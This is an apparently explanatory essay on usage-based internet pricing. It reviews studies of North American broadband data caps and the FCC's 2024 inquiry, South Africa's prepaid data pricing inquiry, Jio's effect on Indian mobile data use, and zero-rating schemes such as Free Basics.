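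## Data caps on home broadband in North America

The Berkeley subjects paid for every megabyte they used. North American broadband companies that charge for use mostly sell a three-part tariff instead, with a monthly fee, a data allowance, and a charge for use beyond the allowance. The companies record how much data each home uses, so economists have been able to study these tariffs using records from tens of thousands of paying customers.

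*Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband* (Nevo, Turner and Williams, 2015) uses the records of 54,801 subscribers to one provider for a billing month in May and June 2012. Of these, 12,316 still had unlimited plans that the provider no longer sold, and 42,485 had plans with caps. The average capped subscriber paid $74.20 a month for 93 gigabytes (GB), plus $3.28 for each GB over the cap. The average unlimited subscriber paid $44.33 a month for a connection less than half as fast.

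Unlimited subscribers used 50 GB on average and capped subscribers 43 GB, although the capped lines were faster. That gap is poor evidence of what caps do, since heavy users had the most reason to keep an old unlimited plan. Capped subscribers used about half their allowance on average, and most were well below the limit, but 9.45% exceeded it. Half of those who exceeded it did so by at least 17 GB, and the median extra charge was $51.

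### What a gigabyte costs before the cap

Data below the cap has a shadow price because using it brings the household closer to the cap. For a household that would rather pay for extra data than cut back, the shadow price is the overage charge per GB multiplied by the probability of exceeding the cap.

Suppose a household has a monthly allowance of 100 GB and pays $3 for each additional GB. It uses 3 GB a day, or 90 GB in a 30-day month. But in one month out of three, on an unpredictable day, someone downloads a 20 GB video game, which raises the total to 110 GB. An extra GB used on the first day of the month therefore has a one-in-three chance of adding $3 to the bill, so its shadow price is $1.

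If nobody has downloaded a game by the end of day 15, the chance that someone still will has fallen to one in five, and the shadow price is 60 cents. By the last day, the shadow price is about five cents. It returns to $1 the next morning, when a new allowance begins, which is a reason to watch a film on the last night instead of the following one.

Suppose instead that the game arrives on day 10. The household has now used 50 GB and is on course for 110 GB. Its allowance won't run out until day 27, but the shadow price is already $3 per GB, because every GB it uses now means one more GB to pay for later. It should give up any use worth less than $3 per GB. A household that uses 150 GB every month has a shadow price of $3 from the first day, so its allowance is in effect a discount. The same reasoning applies to AI subscriptions that sell extra use beyond an allowance.

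### How households behaved near the cap

Many of the subscribers acted roughly as if they had worked out a shadow price. Nevo and colleagues measured how each household's daily use differed from its use at the start of the month, depending on how much of its allowance it had used and how many days were left. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Allowance already used | Days 10–14 | Days 15–19 | Days 20–24 | Day 25 to the end |
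|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | −4% | −4% | +3% | +8% |
| 40–60% | −2% | −11% | −11% | −4% |
| 60–80% | −7% | −11% | −18% | −15% |
| 80–100% | −17% | −23% | −32% | −34% |
| Over 100% | −11% | −30% | −34% | −37% |

Some of these falls may not be a response to price. A household that has spent 80% of its allowance by day 14 has probably had an unusually busy two weeks, and would have used less afterwards anyway. A better test compares use just before and just after the allowance renews, when the shadow price of data changes but a household's habits don't. According to *Demand for residential broadband*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the study, subscribers close to the cap used about 20% less on the last day of the month than on the first day of the next. Those far below the cap used about 10% more on the last day than on the first. Use hardly changed among those well over the cap,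 who expected to pay for extra data in both months.

Subscribers near the cap also used no more than their own average in the first days of the new month, so they seem to have gone without what they skipped rather than postponed it.

The provider helped subscribers track their use by texting and emailing them once they had used half their allowance and by showing the running total on its website. Over 13 months, only 0.13% of capped subscribers could have paid less for a plan that was at least as fast. This looks very good compared with the many telephone and internet customers who overpaid on flat rates, but it is a weak test of whether subscribers chose the right plan, because larger allowances came with faster lines. A household that used little of a big allowance may have wanted the speed or may have made a mistake. In *Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband*, Malone, Turner and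 Williams also found, using data on more than 75,000 subscribers, that people given simple tools keep track of their use very well.

Caps are much harder to live with without such tools. For *You're Capped!*, Chetty, Banks and colleagues interviewed households in South Africa. Caps there averaged 9 GB a month and some were as low as 1 GB, according to Neowin's *Bandwidth caps can create uneasy user experiences, says study*. People could not tell how much data they had left, which programs were using it, or which family member had used it. The study called these problems "invisible balances", "mysterious processes" and "multiple users", according to Madisonian's *Bandwidth Cap Study for the Net Neutrality and Consumer Rights Folks* (2012). Some families went to relatives' homes to use the internet, or switched from the computer to a phone. Others saved data all month and then downloaded as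 much as they could in the last few days, a more extreme version of the 10% rise among the American provider's lighter users.

### What would happen without caps

To estimate what the same subscribers would do under other prices, Nevo and colleagues modeled how a household chooses a plan and then decides each day how much data to use. They defined 16,807 types of household, which differ in how much data they want, how much that varies from day to day, how quickly extra use loses its value, and how much they care about their time and about speed. For each type, they computed the best plan and the best use on every day of the month. They then looked for the mix of types that best reproduced the real records, and 53 types made up almost all of it. They tested the model by predicting use at a second provider, which had no caps, and the predictions were close for both 2012 and 2015.

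By these estimates, subscribers value the service highly but would pay little for extra data. The average subscriber would pay 36 cents a month for one more GB of allowance, and the median subscriber would pay 9 cents. If use were free, a subscriber with the average speed would use about 66 GB a month and get about $165 of value from it. Charging $1 per GB with no monthly fee would reduce use by about half, and charging $5 would reduce it by about 90%.

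They then simulated four sets of plans. Consumer surplus is the value of the service to subscribers minus what they pay. The last column is consumer surplus plus the provider's revenue, without subtracting network costs.

| Plans | Use, GB a month | Speed, Mb/s | Consumer surplus | Revenue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, as sold | 48.2 | 14.2 | $84.7 | $69.4 | $154.1 |
| The same plans and fees, without caps | 60.2 | 10.3 | $111.9 | $42.1 | $154.0 |
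| Unlimited plans typical of US cable in 2012 | 62.0 | 10.8 | $113.5 | $44.8 | $158.3 |
| Unlimited, at the fees that bring in most revenue | 65.4 | 12.6 | $97.1 | $64.3 | $161.4 |

Compared with the same plans without caps, the capped plans cut use by a fifth, or 12 GB, and move about $27 a month per household from subscribers to the provider. The combined benefit to subscribers and the provider barely changes, because the lost use was worth little. If that traffic cost the provider anything to carry, the combined benefit is slightly higher with caps. Nevo and colleagues conclude that caps remove mostly low-value traffic, which is close to what Edell and Varaiya concluded from the Berkeley experiment.

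The comparison with the last row is less favorable to caps. Its unlimited plans produce $7.30 more a month but also 17.2 GB of extra traffic, so they are better overall only if an extra GB costs less than about 42 cents to carry. This provider had plenty of spare capacity at the time, so its cost was probably low, but the study doesn't estimate it. The calculation assumes that the averages count the 7% of households that would drop out (explained in the next paragraphs) as zeros, as the same paper's simulations of fiber service do. If the averages cover only the households that stay, the sum per original household is about $150, and the capped plans are better.

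### The households that a higher flat fee shuts out

If the provider removes the caps and keeps its fees the same, nobody has a reason to leave, because every plan gets better at the same price. But people who had bought a bigger plan for its allowance move to a cheaper one, and revenue falls by 39%. To recover that revenue, the provider has to raise its fees. At the fees that bring in the most revenue, about 7% of those who would subscribe to the capped plans do not subscribe.

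Nevo and colleagues don't describe the households that drop out, but in their model a household leaves when no plan is worth its fee, which will mostly be true of light users. With caps, the provider can keep a cheap plan for them and collect more from heavy users through extra charges and bigger plans. Their result is the clearest estimate in this literature of a flat fee excluding light users, as the $20 fee did in the three-user example and as Fish expected of the telephone. The households that stay are better off on average, so consumer surplus is higher than with caps even though some people have lost the service.

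The 7% comes from a simulation of a change that no provider in the study tried. The simulation compares capped plans at the prices the provider charged with unlimited plans at prices calculated to bring in the most revenue. Caps still shifted money from subscribers to the provider when the economists added a rival that might hold prices down, either a slower DSL service or a phone company's partly fiber network. In an earlier version of the paper, some types of household gained from caps, and the economists warn that the overall effect on subscribers can be sensitive to the exact estimates.

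A larger limitation is that all 54,801 households already had broadband from this company, so the 7% is a share of existing customers and doesn't cover people who had never signed up. Some of those people might have joined for a cheap plan with a small allowance. Others might have stayed away for fear of an unexpected $51 charge, which prepaid phone users don't risk because their data stops when their money runs out.

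### Adding caps to plans that had none

A few years later, another provider introduced caps in one of its markets but not in another. McManus, Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing of Internet Usage Steer Consumers or Meter Usage?*, followed 70,500 households in the two markets for nine months in the second half of the 2010s. The company kept its monthly fees and speeds the same and gave each plan a data allowance. It announced the change several months ahead and told customers each month how their use compared with the coming cap. Once the caps took effect, it automatically charged anyone who went over for a block of extra data.

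Households in the market without caps already used more data, and their use was growing faster, so a simple comparison overstates the fall in use, putting it at 24 GB a month. The economists matched each household in the capped market with similar ones in the other market, based on their past use and their plans, which reduced the estimate to about 7 GB a month, or 6%.

Judging by the matched households, 84% of capped households would have paid less than 30 cents a month extra if they had changed nothing, and these households barely changed their use or their bills. Nearly all of the effect came from the tenth of households facing the largest increases. They cut their use by 19% and paid $10.90 more a month, an increase of 8.5%. They were also 3.6 times as likely as their matches to move up to a more expensive plan. Those that moved up hardly reduced their use, while the others in this group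 cut theirs by 27%.

Because cable companies also sell television, regulators worried that caps would push customers from streaming video back to cable TV. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the US, restricted caps for this reason when the cable company Charter bought Time Warner Cable in 2016. McManus and colleagues found no sign that caps did this. Capped households reduced streaming by about the same percentage as their other use, and the number with a TV subscription did not rise overall. Among households that stayed on their plan, Netflix use fell less than YouTube use, probably because people valued Netflix more.

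In this market, the provider kept the old fees and added a charge for heavy use, so the caps raised prices for heavy users without lowering them for anyone else. Over several years, the extra revenue might have let the company keep its basic fee lower than it would otherwise have been, but nine months is too short to show that. The study also followed households that were already customers, so it can't show whether the caps put off new ones.

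### Light users and the evening rush

Malone and colleagues found that light users paid up to forty times as much per GB as heavy users, and took this as a sign of how much light users subsidize heavy ones. For example, a household that uses 2 GB on a $40 plan pays $20 per GB, while one that uses 140 GB on a $70 plan pays 50 cents. But price per GB is a poor measure of a subsidy, because the line to the house, the modem and the billing cost the provider about the same for both households. The light user subsidizes the heavy one only if the heavy user's extra traffic costs the provider more than the extra $30 that user pays.

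Most of that extra cost comes from traffic at busy times, when the provider has to build enough capacity for everyone at once. A monthly cap counts a GB used at four in the morning the same as a GB used at nine in the evening, and subscribers trying to avoid extra charges cut their use by about the same proportion at all hours. Caps therefore reduce evening traffic, but they also reduce off-peak use that would have cost the provider almost nothing.

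Malone, Nevo and Williams (2021) studied other remedies for congestion in *The Tragedy of the Last Mile*, using hourly records for 46,667 subscribers in 2015. The subscribers' provider had one of the most congested networks in the country. It also had caps, which subscribers exceeded in only about 2.5% of months. About 70% of use came between noon and midnight. When the provider split overloaded neighborhood equipment in two, the share of data lost or delayed fell by 27% and daily use rose by 7%, so congestion had been limiting use.

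They estimated that removing congestion in busy hours would raise consumer surplus by 20%, whereas most subscribers would pay little for a larger allowance or a faster advertised speed. In their simulations, charging more at busy times hardly changed use, because people want to watch video in the evening. Higher prices at busy times worked much better when combined with technology that lets people download overnight and watch later. Slowing the connections of people who had used up their allowance, instead of charging them extra, slightly increased total use, because some people minded a slow line less than an extra charge and no longer held back as they neared the cap.

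### The FCC's inquiry

On October 15, 2024, the FCC opened an inquiry into data caps on home and mobile internet service. Nearly 3,000 people had complained to the agency about limits and extra charges (Free Press, *FCC Announces Plan to Examine the Broadband Industry's Use of 'Data Caps'*, 2024). The inquiry passed 3–2, and Republican commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington voted against it (Communications Daily, *FCC Launches Proceeding on Broadband Data Caps*, 2024). The FCC asked how providers use caps, how caps affect customers and competition, and whether it has the legal power to act.

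The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2024) and other groups asked the FCC to write rules ending data caps. They argued that caps have little technical purpose, mainly raise profits, and hurt the poorest customers most. The evidence partly supports them. A monthly cap is a crude way to reduce evening congestion, and caps raised the provider's revenue in both studies of subscribers' bills and usage. However, neither study reports results by income, and heavy users aren't necessarily rich or poor.

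Carr replied in a dissent, reprinted by Telecom Ramblings (2024), that capped plans are more affordable than unlimited ones and that banning them would amount to regulating prices. In Nevo and colleagues' simulation, when caps are removed, the fees that bring in the most revenue drive some households out of the market, which partly supports his argument. But the provider that McManus and colleagues studied added caps without lowering any fee. Whether a ban would make the cheapest plans more expensive depends on how providers reset their fees and how much competition they face.

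ICLE, a think tank that applies economics to law, also defended caps, arguing that they help providers recover the large fixed cost of their networks and pay for more capacity. Nevo and colleagues did find that providers have too little reason to invest. They estimated that a cable company that upgraded to fiber and charged $70 a month would take about 149 months to earn back the cost, or 27 months if the benefits to customers were also counted. Caps bring in more revenue, but none of these studies shows that providers spend it on their networks.

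Trade groups for cable and wireless companies told the FCC that it had no authority over data caps. A court had already suspended the agency's net neutrality order, which would have given it a firmer legal basis for regulating them. After winning the November 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump chose Brendan Carr to lead the FCC. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected a Republican majority to withdraw the inquiry into caps or let it lapse (*FCC Seeks Comment on Broadband Data Caps*, 2024), and Broadband Breakfast's *Providers Want FCC Data Cap Inquiry Dropped* called the inquiry "almost certainly dead". The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *FCC inquiry into the impact of broadband data caps* (2024) ends with the close of the first round of comments on November 14, 2024.

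## Prepaid mobile data in South Africa and India

While home broadband customers in North America are billed a monthly fee, most mobile customers in South Africa and India pay in advance. They load money, called airtime, onto a SIM card and spend it on calls, texts and data. They have no contract or monthly fee, and service stops when the money runs out.

### Buying data in small amounts

Prepaid customers can pay for data directly from airtime at a metered price per megabyte (MB), which the networks call out-of-bundle use. They can also pay a small fee from their airtime for a bundle, a data allowance that expires after an hour, a day, a week or a month. Using one more MB of a bundle costs nothing, but it has a shadow price because it brings the customer closer to having to buy another bundle or go without.

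In November 2019, Vodacom, South Africa's largest mobile network, sold 15 MB of data valid for 30 days for about 10 rand (R10, then roughly 70 US cents). The company estimated from census figures that people in the poorest tenth of the areas it served had an average income of R843 a month. The 15 MB bundle cost just over 1% of that income, while a monthly bundle of 1 gigabyte (GB), at R115, cost 14%. People who earn money by the day can buy the small bundle only when they have cash.

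At about 2 MB for a web page, the same 15 MB bundle covers only seven pages a month. It is also the most expensive bundle per MB, according to prices in Competition Commission South Africa's *Data Services Market Inquiry Final Report* (2019). The table lists Vodacom's 30-day prepaid bundles before and after a round of price cuts in 2019, with the price per MB calculated at 1,000 MB to the GB.

| Bundle | Old price | Cents per MB | November 2019 price | Cents per MB |
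|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MB | R10 | 67 | R10 | 67 |
| 250 MB | R63 | 25 | R49 | 20 |
| 500 MB | R100 | 20 | R79 | 16 |
| 1 GB | R149 | 15 | R115 | 12 |
| 5 GB | R405 | 8 | R349 | 7 |
| 10 GB | R605 | 6 | R469 | 4.7 |
| 20 GB | R1,010 | 5 | R699 | 3.5 |

Before the cuts, Vodacom's smallest bundle cost 13 times as much per MB as its largest. Afterwards it cost 19 times as much, because Vodacom did not cut the prices of bundles of 100 MB or less. In December 2018, all four main operators charged between 2.7 and 3.8 times as much per MB for a bundle of 20 to 30 MB as for a 1 GB bundle.

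Customers could avoid the high price of monthly data by buying bundles that expired sooner. Vodacom charged 9.6 times as much for 1 GB lasting a month as for 1 GB lasting an hour, which puts the hourly bundle at about R12. A customer with R10 or R12 could therefore choose between seven web pages spread over a month and an hour of nearly unlimited internet. Four weekly bundles cost at least as much as a monthly one, so customers could not get cheap continuous service by buying short bundles back to back.

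### How people make data last

Mathur, Schlotfeldt and Chetty (2015), in *A Mixed-Methods Study Of Mobile Users' Data Usage Practices In South Africa*, combined a large survey with interviews and logs of actual use. They found that people were extremely conscious of cost and, among other tactics, disconnected their phones from the mobile internet to save data. American households near their broadband caps also cut back, by up to about a third, but they stayed connected. A phone that is offline most of the day can't receive a message about a job or a sick relative, and measurements of data use don't capture that loss.

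Free Wi-Fi would help, but there isn't much of it where poor people live. *A First Look At Mobile Internet Use in Township Communities* measured data use on the phones of seven high school students and seven office and other knowledge workers in two Cape Town townships. Their median mobile data use was well above their Wi-Fi use despite the cost, though they preferred Wi-Fi for video. The sample is too small to represent the country, but the result fits the Competition Commission's explanation that the networks could charge small buyers so much because poorer customers have no alternative to mobile data, while wealthier ones have Wi-Fi at home or at work.

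Users can also lose money by saving a bundle until it expires, or by slipping into out-of-bundle use without noticing. In July 2018, customers of MTN, the second-largest network, who used 1 to 2 GB of bundle data paid about 25 times as much per MB outside a bundle as inside one. On Vodacom they paid about seven times as much. The commission thought that charges like these pushed people to buy bigger bundles than they needed. This resembles the insurance motive behind flat-rate bias, except that the people paying for the insurance are among the poorest customers.

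### Whether poorer customers paid more

The inquiry, which ran from August 2017 to December 2019, concluded that Vodacom's and MTN's prices were "anti-poor". The companies argued that the list prices, which nobody disputed, were misleading because poorer customers bought short-validity bundles and received free and promotional data, and so paid no more per MB than richer ones.

The networks don't record customers' incomes, so the Competition Commission used the amount of data people bought as a stand-in. MTN customers who used only 5 to 10 MB of bundle data in July 2018 paid more than 20 times as much per MB as those who used 1 to 2 GB. With free data and out-of-bundle use included, the gap was about ten times on MTN and five on Vodacom. But only about 1% or less of the phone numbers in either sample fell in the 5 to 10 MB range. The largest group of bundle users, who used 100 to 500 MB,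 paid about 2.4 times as much per MB as the 1 to 2 GB group on MTN and 1.75 times as much on Vodacom.

People who buy little data are not necessarily poor, and each company proposed another measure. MTN ranked customers by their total monthly spending on calls, texts and data, and reported that the lowest spenders paid the least per MB. This measure is partly circular, since a low price per MB itself reduces spending. MTN had also been giving 1 GB to every new SIM card, and some customers signed up for several to collect it, which made them look like low spenders with plenty of cheap data. When the commission left out free data and weighted customers equally rather than by data use, the lowest spenders paid considerably more per MB.

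Those choices matter as much as MTN's did. Leaving out free data removes a discount that poorer customers received. Equal weighting describes the typical customer better, but it counts someone who used 2 MB at a very high price as much as someone who used 2 GB. With free data included, the commission's own version of the MTN figures showed low spenders paying mostly similar or somewhat higher prices, which is a much weaker result.

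Vodacom estimated customers' income by matching where each phone spent the night to the 2011 census. The company had to correct errors in its data twice, including bundles whose buyers appeared to have used more than 100% of them. Taken at face value, the data show that people in low-income areas paid more for most of the period from January 2016 to April 2019, and that the gap closed only near the end. It closed largely because people in those areas moved from monthly bundles to short ones. According to one operator's figures, the mobile data that lower-income customers bought was valid for less than a third of a month on average.

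Despite their different conclusions, both sides agreed that poorer customers could get close to the average price richer ones paid by giving up continuous access. The commission considered short bundles an inferior service, so it did not accept them as an answer to the complaint. That judgement is fair for messaging and job-hunting, which need a phone that is always reachable, but an hourly bundle may be the better product for downloading a film, whatever the customer's income.

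The networks also said that small bundles cost more per MB to supply, because the SIM card, the shop's commission and network coverage cost the same however little a customer uses. For the same reason, price per GB was a poor measure of cross-subsidy on American broadband. But the companies gave no figures to show that these costs matched the price gaps, and these costs can't explain why 1 GB cost more for a month than for an hour. Monthly bundles cost significantly more even after allowing for data that expired unused. Vodacom's prices in South Africa, for calls and data together, were 15 to 25% above its costs including a fair return on capital, though a customer who spent R10 a month may still have brought in less than it cost to serve them.

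Contract customers paid far less per gigabyte. Vodacom offered them 20 GB, plus another 20 GB for use at night, for as little as R199 a month, while its prepaid customers paid R149 for 1 GB. It could charge such different prices because the two groups hardly overlapped. Contracts and home fiber both suit people with a steady income, and fiber builders need at least 40% of the households in an area to sign up for a monthly fee to break even. The commission found a few ways to serve people without one. In Mankosi, a rural community of about 6,000 people, a local project called Zenzeleni sold unlimited Wi-Fi for R25 a month, about half the price of Vodacom's 250 MB bundle. A flat rate can therefore reach poor people if the fee is low enough, at least within range of the Wi-Fi.

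### What the inquiry changed

The commission gave Vodacom and MTN two months to agree to price cuts or face prosecution, and thought there was room for cuts of 30 to 50%, especially on monthly bundles. It also wanted every 30-day bundle under 500 MB to cost the same per MB as the 500 MB one, unless the company could prove a difference in cost. At November 2019 prices, that would have cut the 15 MB bundle from R10 to about R2.40. It wanted all networks to give prepaid customers some free data every day, tell each customer monthly what they had actually paid per MB, and exempt the sites of charities and schools from data charges.

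The companies had objected to an earlier version, which would have limited the gap between small bundles and the 1 GB bundle to 25%. Telkom, a smaller network, pointed out that an operator could comply by raising the price of 1 GB. Richard Feasey, an expert for Vodacom, argued that the rule would make poor customers spend more and rich ones less. Both outcomes are possible when a regulator limits the ratio between two prices but not the prices themselves, which may be why the commission asked for changes to both.

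Four companies agreed to carry out the recommendations, including lower average prices and free access to the sites of charities and schools, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *South Africa* (2020). The Competition Tribunal made the agreements with MTN and Vodacom binding in March and June 2020. Vodacom cut the price of its 1 GB monthly bundle from R149 to R99 in April 2020 and to R85 a year later, a total cut of 43%. Because the level and the form of the price changed together, a rise in data use after 2020 would not show which change caused it.

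### Jio's entry in India

India had a similar system of small, expiring prepaid bundles until September 2016, when Reliance Jio, a new network owned by the conglomerate Reliance Industries, began giving away calls and data. The free period lasted until the end of March 2017, and Jio gained 100 million subscribers in its first six months. It then charged 303 rupees (under $5) for 28 days with 1 GB a day, plus 99 rupees for a year's membership. Rivals had been charging about 250 rupees for 1 GB a month. Jio customers who used up their daily gigabyte could stay online at a very low speed until the next day. The other networks copied the daily allowance, and several of them merged or closed.

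The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, which collects figures from all the networks, recorded the following for the country as a whole.

| | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile data subscribers at the end of the year | 282 million | 578 million |
| Data used per subscriber per month | 0.27 GB | 7.7 GB |
| Networks' revenue per GB | 269 rupees | 12 rupees |

The number of subscribers doubled, and each used about 28 times as much data. Because the price of a GB fell by about 96%, the average subscriber's monthly spending on data rose only from about 73 rupees to 90. The figures in the table count SIM cards, and many Indians took a Jio card while keeping their old one, so the number of people online grew by less than the number of subscribers, and data use per person grew by more than use per subscriber.

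Jio's plan sold a data allowance, as the old bundles did, so it was less of a change from metering to a flat rate than it appears. For about 50 rupees more, a customer got 28 GB instead of 1 GB, which is almost entirely a change in how much data the money bought, not in the form of pricing. The free months can't help separate the effects of these two changes, because a free service has no pricing structure.

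Jio's plan changed the form of pricing by changing what happened when a user reached the cap. On a monthly bundle, watching a video on the third day could leave someone offline for the other 27, so users had a reason to ration every MB from the start. On Jio's plan, the same video would at most slow the connection for one evening. Average use in 2018 was about a quarter of a GB a day, so an average user with a 1 GB daily allowance would rarely have had a reason to hold back. This probably raised use. But a monthly bundle of 28 GB would also have removed most of the reason to hold back, and nobody offered one at that price for comparison.

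During the same four years, Jio also built a new 4G network that reached places where data had been slow or missing. Cheap smartphones were spreading, and in 2017 Jio began supplying a basic 4G phone for a refundable deposit of 1,500 rupees. Data use was already growing before Jio arrived. Its entry is strong evidence that a very large price cut brings in new users and multiplies their use, but only weak evidence about the effect of daily allowances.

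A later price rise better separates the effect on how many people subscribe from the effect on how much each one uses, though on a smaller scale. Jio, which has since bundled an AI subscription with some of its plans, raised its prices by roughly 12 to 25% in July 2024 but kept the daily data allowances. Over the next three months it lost about 11 million of its 490 million subscribers, while average use among the rest rose slightly, to about 31 GB a month. A higher fee should have this effect when extra data within the allowance is free. However, many of those who left were probably dropping a second SIM card.

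### People who have coverage but stay offline

Many people still don't use mobile internet, which is surprising if prepaid data makes it so cheap to start. According to GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade body, 3.1 billion people live within reach of a mobile broadband network but do not use mobile internet, which the industry calls the usage gap. About 0.3 billion more have no coverage. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) reports that networks cover 92% of people in Africa, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device.

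These figures leave out people who go online by other means, such as a shared phone or a computer at work. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counts anyone who uses the internet and estimates that about 2 billion people are offline in 2026 (Pham, 2026, *Two billion people remain offline despite global internet growth, says ITU*).

In the low- and middle-income countries that GSMA surveys, the price of a handset was the largest reported barrier to starting to use mobile internet, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest kind of internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. The price of data matters more once people have started using the internet. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* lists it, along with the cost of devices, among the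 main things that keep existing users from doing more online.

Prepaid data doesn't lower the price of a phone, which people need before they can use the data. Even a R500 smartphone, which the two big South African networks had begun to sell by 2019, cost as much as fifty of Vodacom's 15 MB bundles. BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier* reported from GSMA's 2025 figures that about 2 billion people, or roughly two-thirds of the usage gap, had no device that could go online. A different data tariff could directly help only the remaining third, and some of them stay offline because they can't read well, lack the skills or fear fraud.

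GSMA has also estimated that a $30 smartphone would have been affordable for almost 1.6 billion of the people in the gap, about half, and a $20 one for around 2.2 billion, or 70%. These are upper limits on how much of the gap phone prices explain, since people who can afford a phone may still not want one or know how to use it. GSMA represents the networks that set data prices, so it has an interest in concluding that phone prices are the problem. But SOS, a South African coalition that campaigns for public broadcasting and has no such interest, told the inquiry that research in the country had found the cost of devices to be the main reason people were not online.

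Phones are now getting more expensive, partly because of demand from AI data centers. By early 2026 memory chips cost over twice as much as they had six months before, and their prices rose by another 80 to 90% in the second quarter. GSMA says this has put a $20 or $30 smartphone out of reach for now. About 160 million people started using mobile internet in 2025, 30 million fewer than in 2024.

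## Free Basics and other services exempt from data charges

South Africa's competition inquiry wanted phone companies to let people visit the websites of charities and schools without using up their data. Exempting chosen websites or apps from data charges, known as zero-rating, was already common, but phone companies mostly did it for Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. The best-known scheme was Free Basics, which Facebook ran with phone companies in dozens of countries and presented as a way to bring poor people online.

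On an ordinary prepaid plan, all websites and apps draw on the same data bundle, so a megabyte costs the same whatever the customer uses it for. Zero-rating makes data free for a few services without changing the price of anything else. Hoskins (2019) points out in *Beyond ‘zero sum’* that zero-rating appeals to people only because their data is limited.

How much a customer gains from an exempt service depends on whether they buy any data. A customer who buys a 15 MB bundle, like the one Vodacom sold for R10, and uses 7 MB of it on WhatsApp has 8 MB left, enough for about four web pages. If WhatsApp becomes free, the customer can use the whole bundle on the web and open about seven pages. Someone who buys no data gets only WhatsApp.

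### How Free Basics and Wikipedia Zero worked

Facebook started Internet.org in 2013 and renamed its app Free Basics in September 2015. Subscribers of a participating phone company could open a set of simple websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. They paid the normal rate for data when they followed links to other sites.

When Fortune (2015) reported the new name, the service covered 19 countries. Websites paid nothing to join, and phone companies carried their traffic for free, presumably hoping to sell more data later or win subscribers from rivals. If the traffic cost the phone companies anything, their paying customers or shareholders covered it. Hoskins notes that companies keep the terms of such deals secret, so outsiders can't tell whether money also changed hands.

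Facebook decided which sites Free Basics included. After critics complained that it had picked a handful of partners, it opened the service in May 2015 to any developer whose site used little data, worked on basic phones and encouraged people to explore the wider internet. *Zero Rating & Internet Adoption* (Bates, Bavitz and Hessekiel, 2017), a summary of a Harvard workshop, reports that on some networks Free Basics still started on a page of selected apps. All traffic passed through Facebook's servers, which critics saw as a threat to privacy.

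The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, launched Wikipedia Zero in 2012 without a commercial sponsor. It invited any phone company to stop charging for the data people used to read or edit the encyclopedia. Ninety-seven companies in 72 countries took part. An estimated 800 million people had access, but far fewer may have tried it.

Most zero-rating was more ordinary than either scheme. In mid-2017 Hoskins recorded the plans sold in four countries by every phone company with more than a tenth of the market. The table counts exempt apps and cheap bundles that work only on certain apps, which Hoskins calls "near-zero" rating.

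| Country | Contract plans with zero-rating | Prepaid plans with zero-rating | Zero-rated offers that include a global platform such as Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 33% | 76% | 84% |
| Colombia | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mexico | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| South Africa | 10% | 33% | 100% |

In the three Latin American countries, contract customers typically got a data allowance plus unlimited use of a few apps. Prepaid customers typically bought a small, short-lived bundle that worked only on those apps, so they had less choice and still had to pay.

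### The arguments for and against

Supporters of zero-rating say it lets people who can't afford data, or who don't know what the internet offers, get online for free, and that some of them will then buy data. Facebook said that half of people who came online through Free Basics were paying for data within 30 days. Supporters also argue that exempting Facebook takes nothing from anyone, because a ban would leave the rest of the internet as expensive as before. A small phone company can also use a free app to win customers from a bigger one, as Cell C, the third-largest network in Hoskins's South African figures, did with Free Basics.

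Opponents object that a company, not the user, chooses what is free. A new messaging app has to compete with WhatsApp even though its users pay for data and WhatsApp's don't. The phone company may also favor its own services. Telcel, which had 70% of Mexico's mobile internet subscriptions, exempted its own video service on two-thirds of its contract plans. Critics fear that poor people will end up with a separate, smaller internet and may not realize it. In a 2015 survey, 65% of Nigerians and 61% of Indonesians agreed that "Facebook is the internet", compared with 5% of Americans.

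Much of the disagreement is about whether users of free services would be online without them. Even a narrow internet benefits people who would otherwise be offline. For people who would be online anyway, zero-rating mainly shifts their attention to the exempt apps, with little benefit to offset the harm to competition.

### Whether free services bring people online

The largest survey on this question came from the Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), a coalition of governments, companies and charities whose sponsors include Google. Its report, *Mobile Data Services* (2016), covered 1,000 mobile internet users in each of Bangladesh, Colombia, Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines.

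Only 10% of these 8,000 people had ever used a zero-rated service. The share ranged from under 1% in Nigeria to about a fifth in Bangladesh and the Philippines. Of those who had used one, 12% first went online that way, and three-quarters combined the free service with another connection, such as a paid plan or public Wi-Fi. Most of them seem to have used it to make their paid data last longer.

A4AI also found that 28% of the people who had tried zero-rating had since left it for a paid plan, and 35% used both. This doesn't show that free services turn people into paying customers, because many of them were probably paying before. Likewise, Facebook's figure of 50% doesn't show how many of those people would have bought data without Free Basics.

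The survey also can't show how many people zero-rating brings online, because A4AI questioned only people who already used the mobile internet. In all eight countries, these users were a minority, and they were richer, better educated and more often male than the rest of the population. Nearly two-thirds of the sample had been to college. A reader of A4AI's summary pointed out that the survey had no breakdown by income. The questionnaire opened in the phone's web browser, so someone whose only connection was Free Basics might not have been able to answer it.

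The 12% figure is the share of zero-rating users who first came online through a free service, and most zero-rating users were bound to be experienced because most internet users were. *The data packages users really want* (2016), from the Web Foundation, the charity that set up A4AI, argued that even doubling the figure would not make zero-rating a major way to bring people online. But the better comparison is with everyone who had recently come online. People who started with a free service made up about 1.2% of the whole sample (12% of 10%). If a tenth of the sample had come online since these services began, about one in eight of those newcomers would have started with a free service, and doubling the figure would make it one in four.

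Even that would not show how many of them would have stayed offline otherwise. A better study would follow people, including those who are offline, in similar places with and without a free service, and compare how many start using the internet. Economists studied American data caps in much this way. Bates and colleagues noted that research on zero-rating and adoption would sometimes need usage records held by phone companies.

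### How much more people use an exempt app

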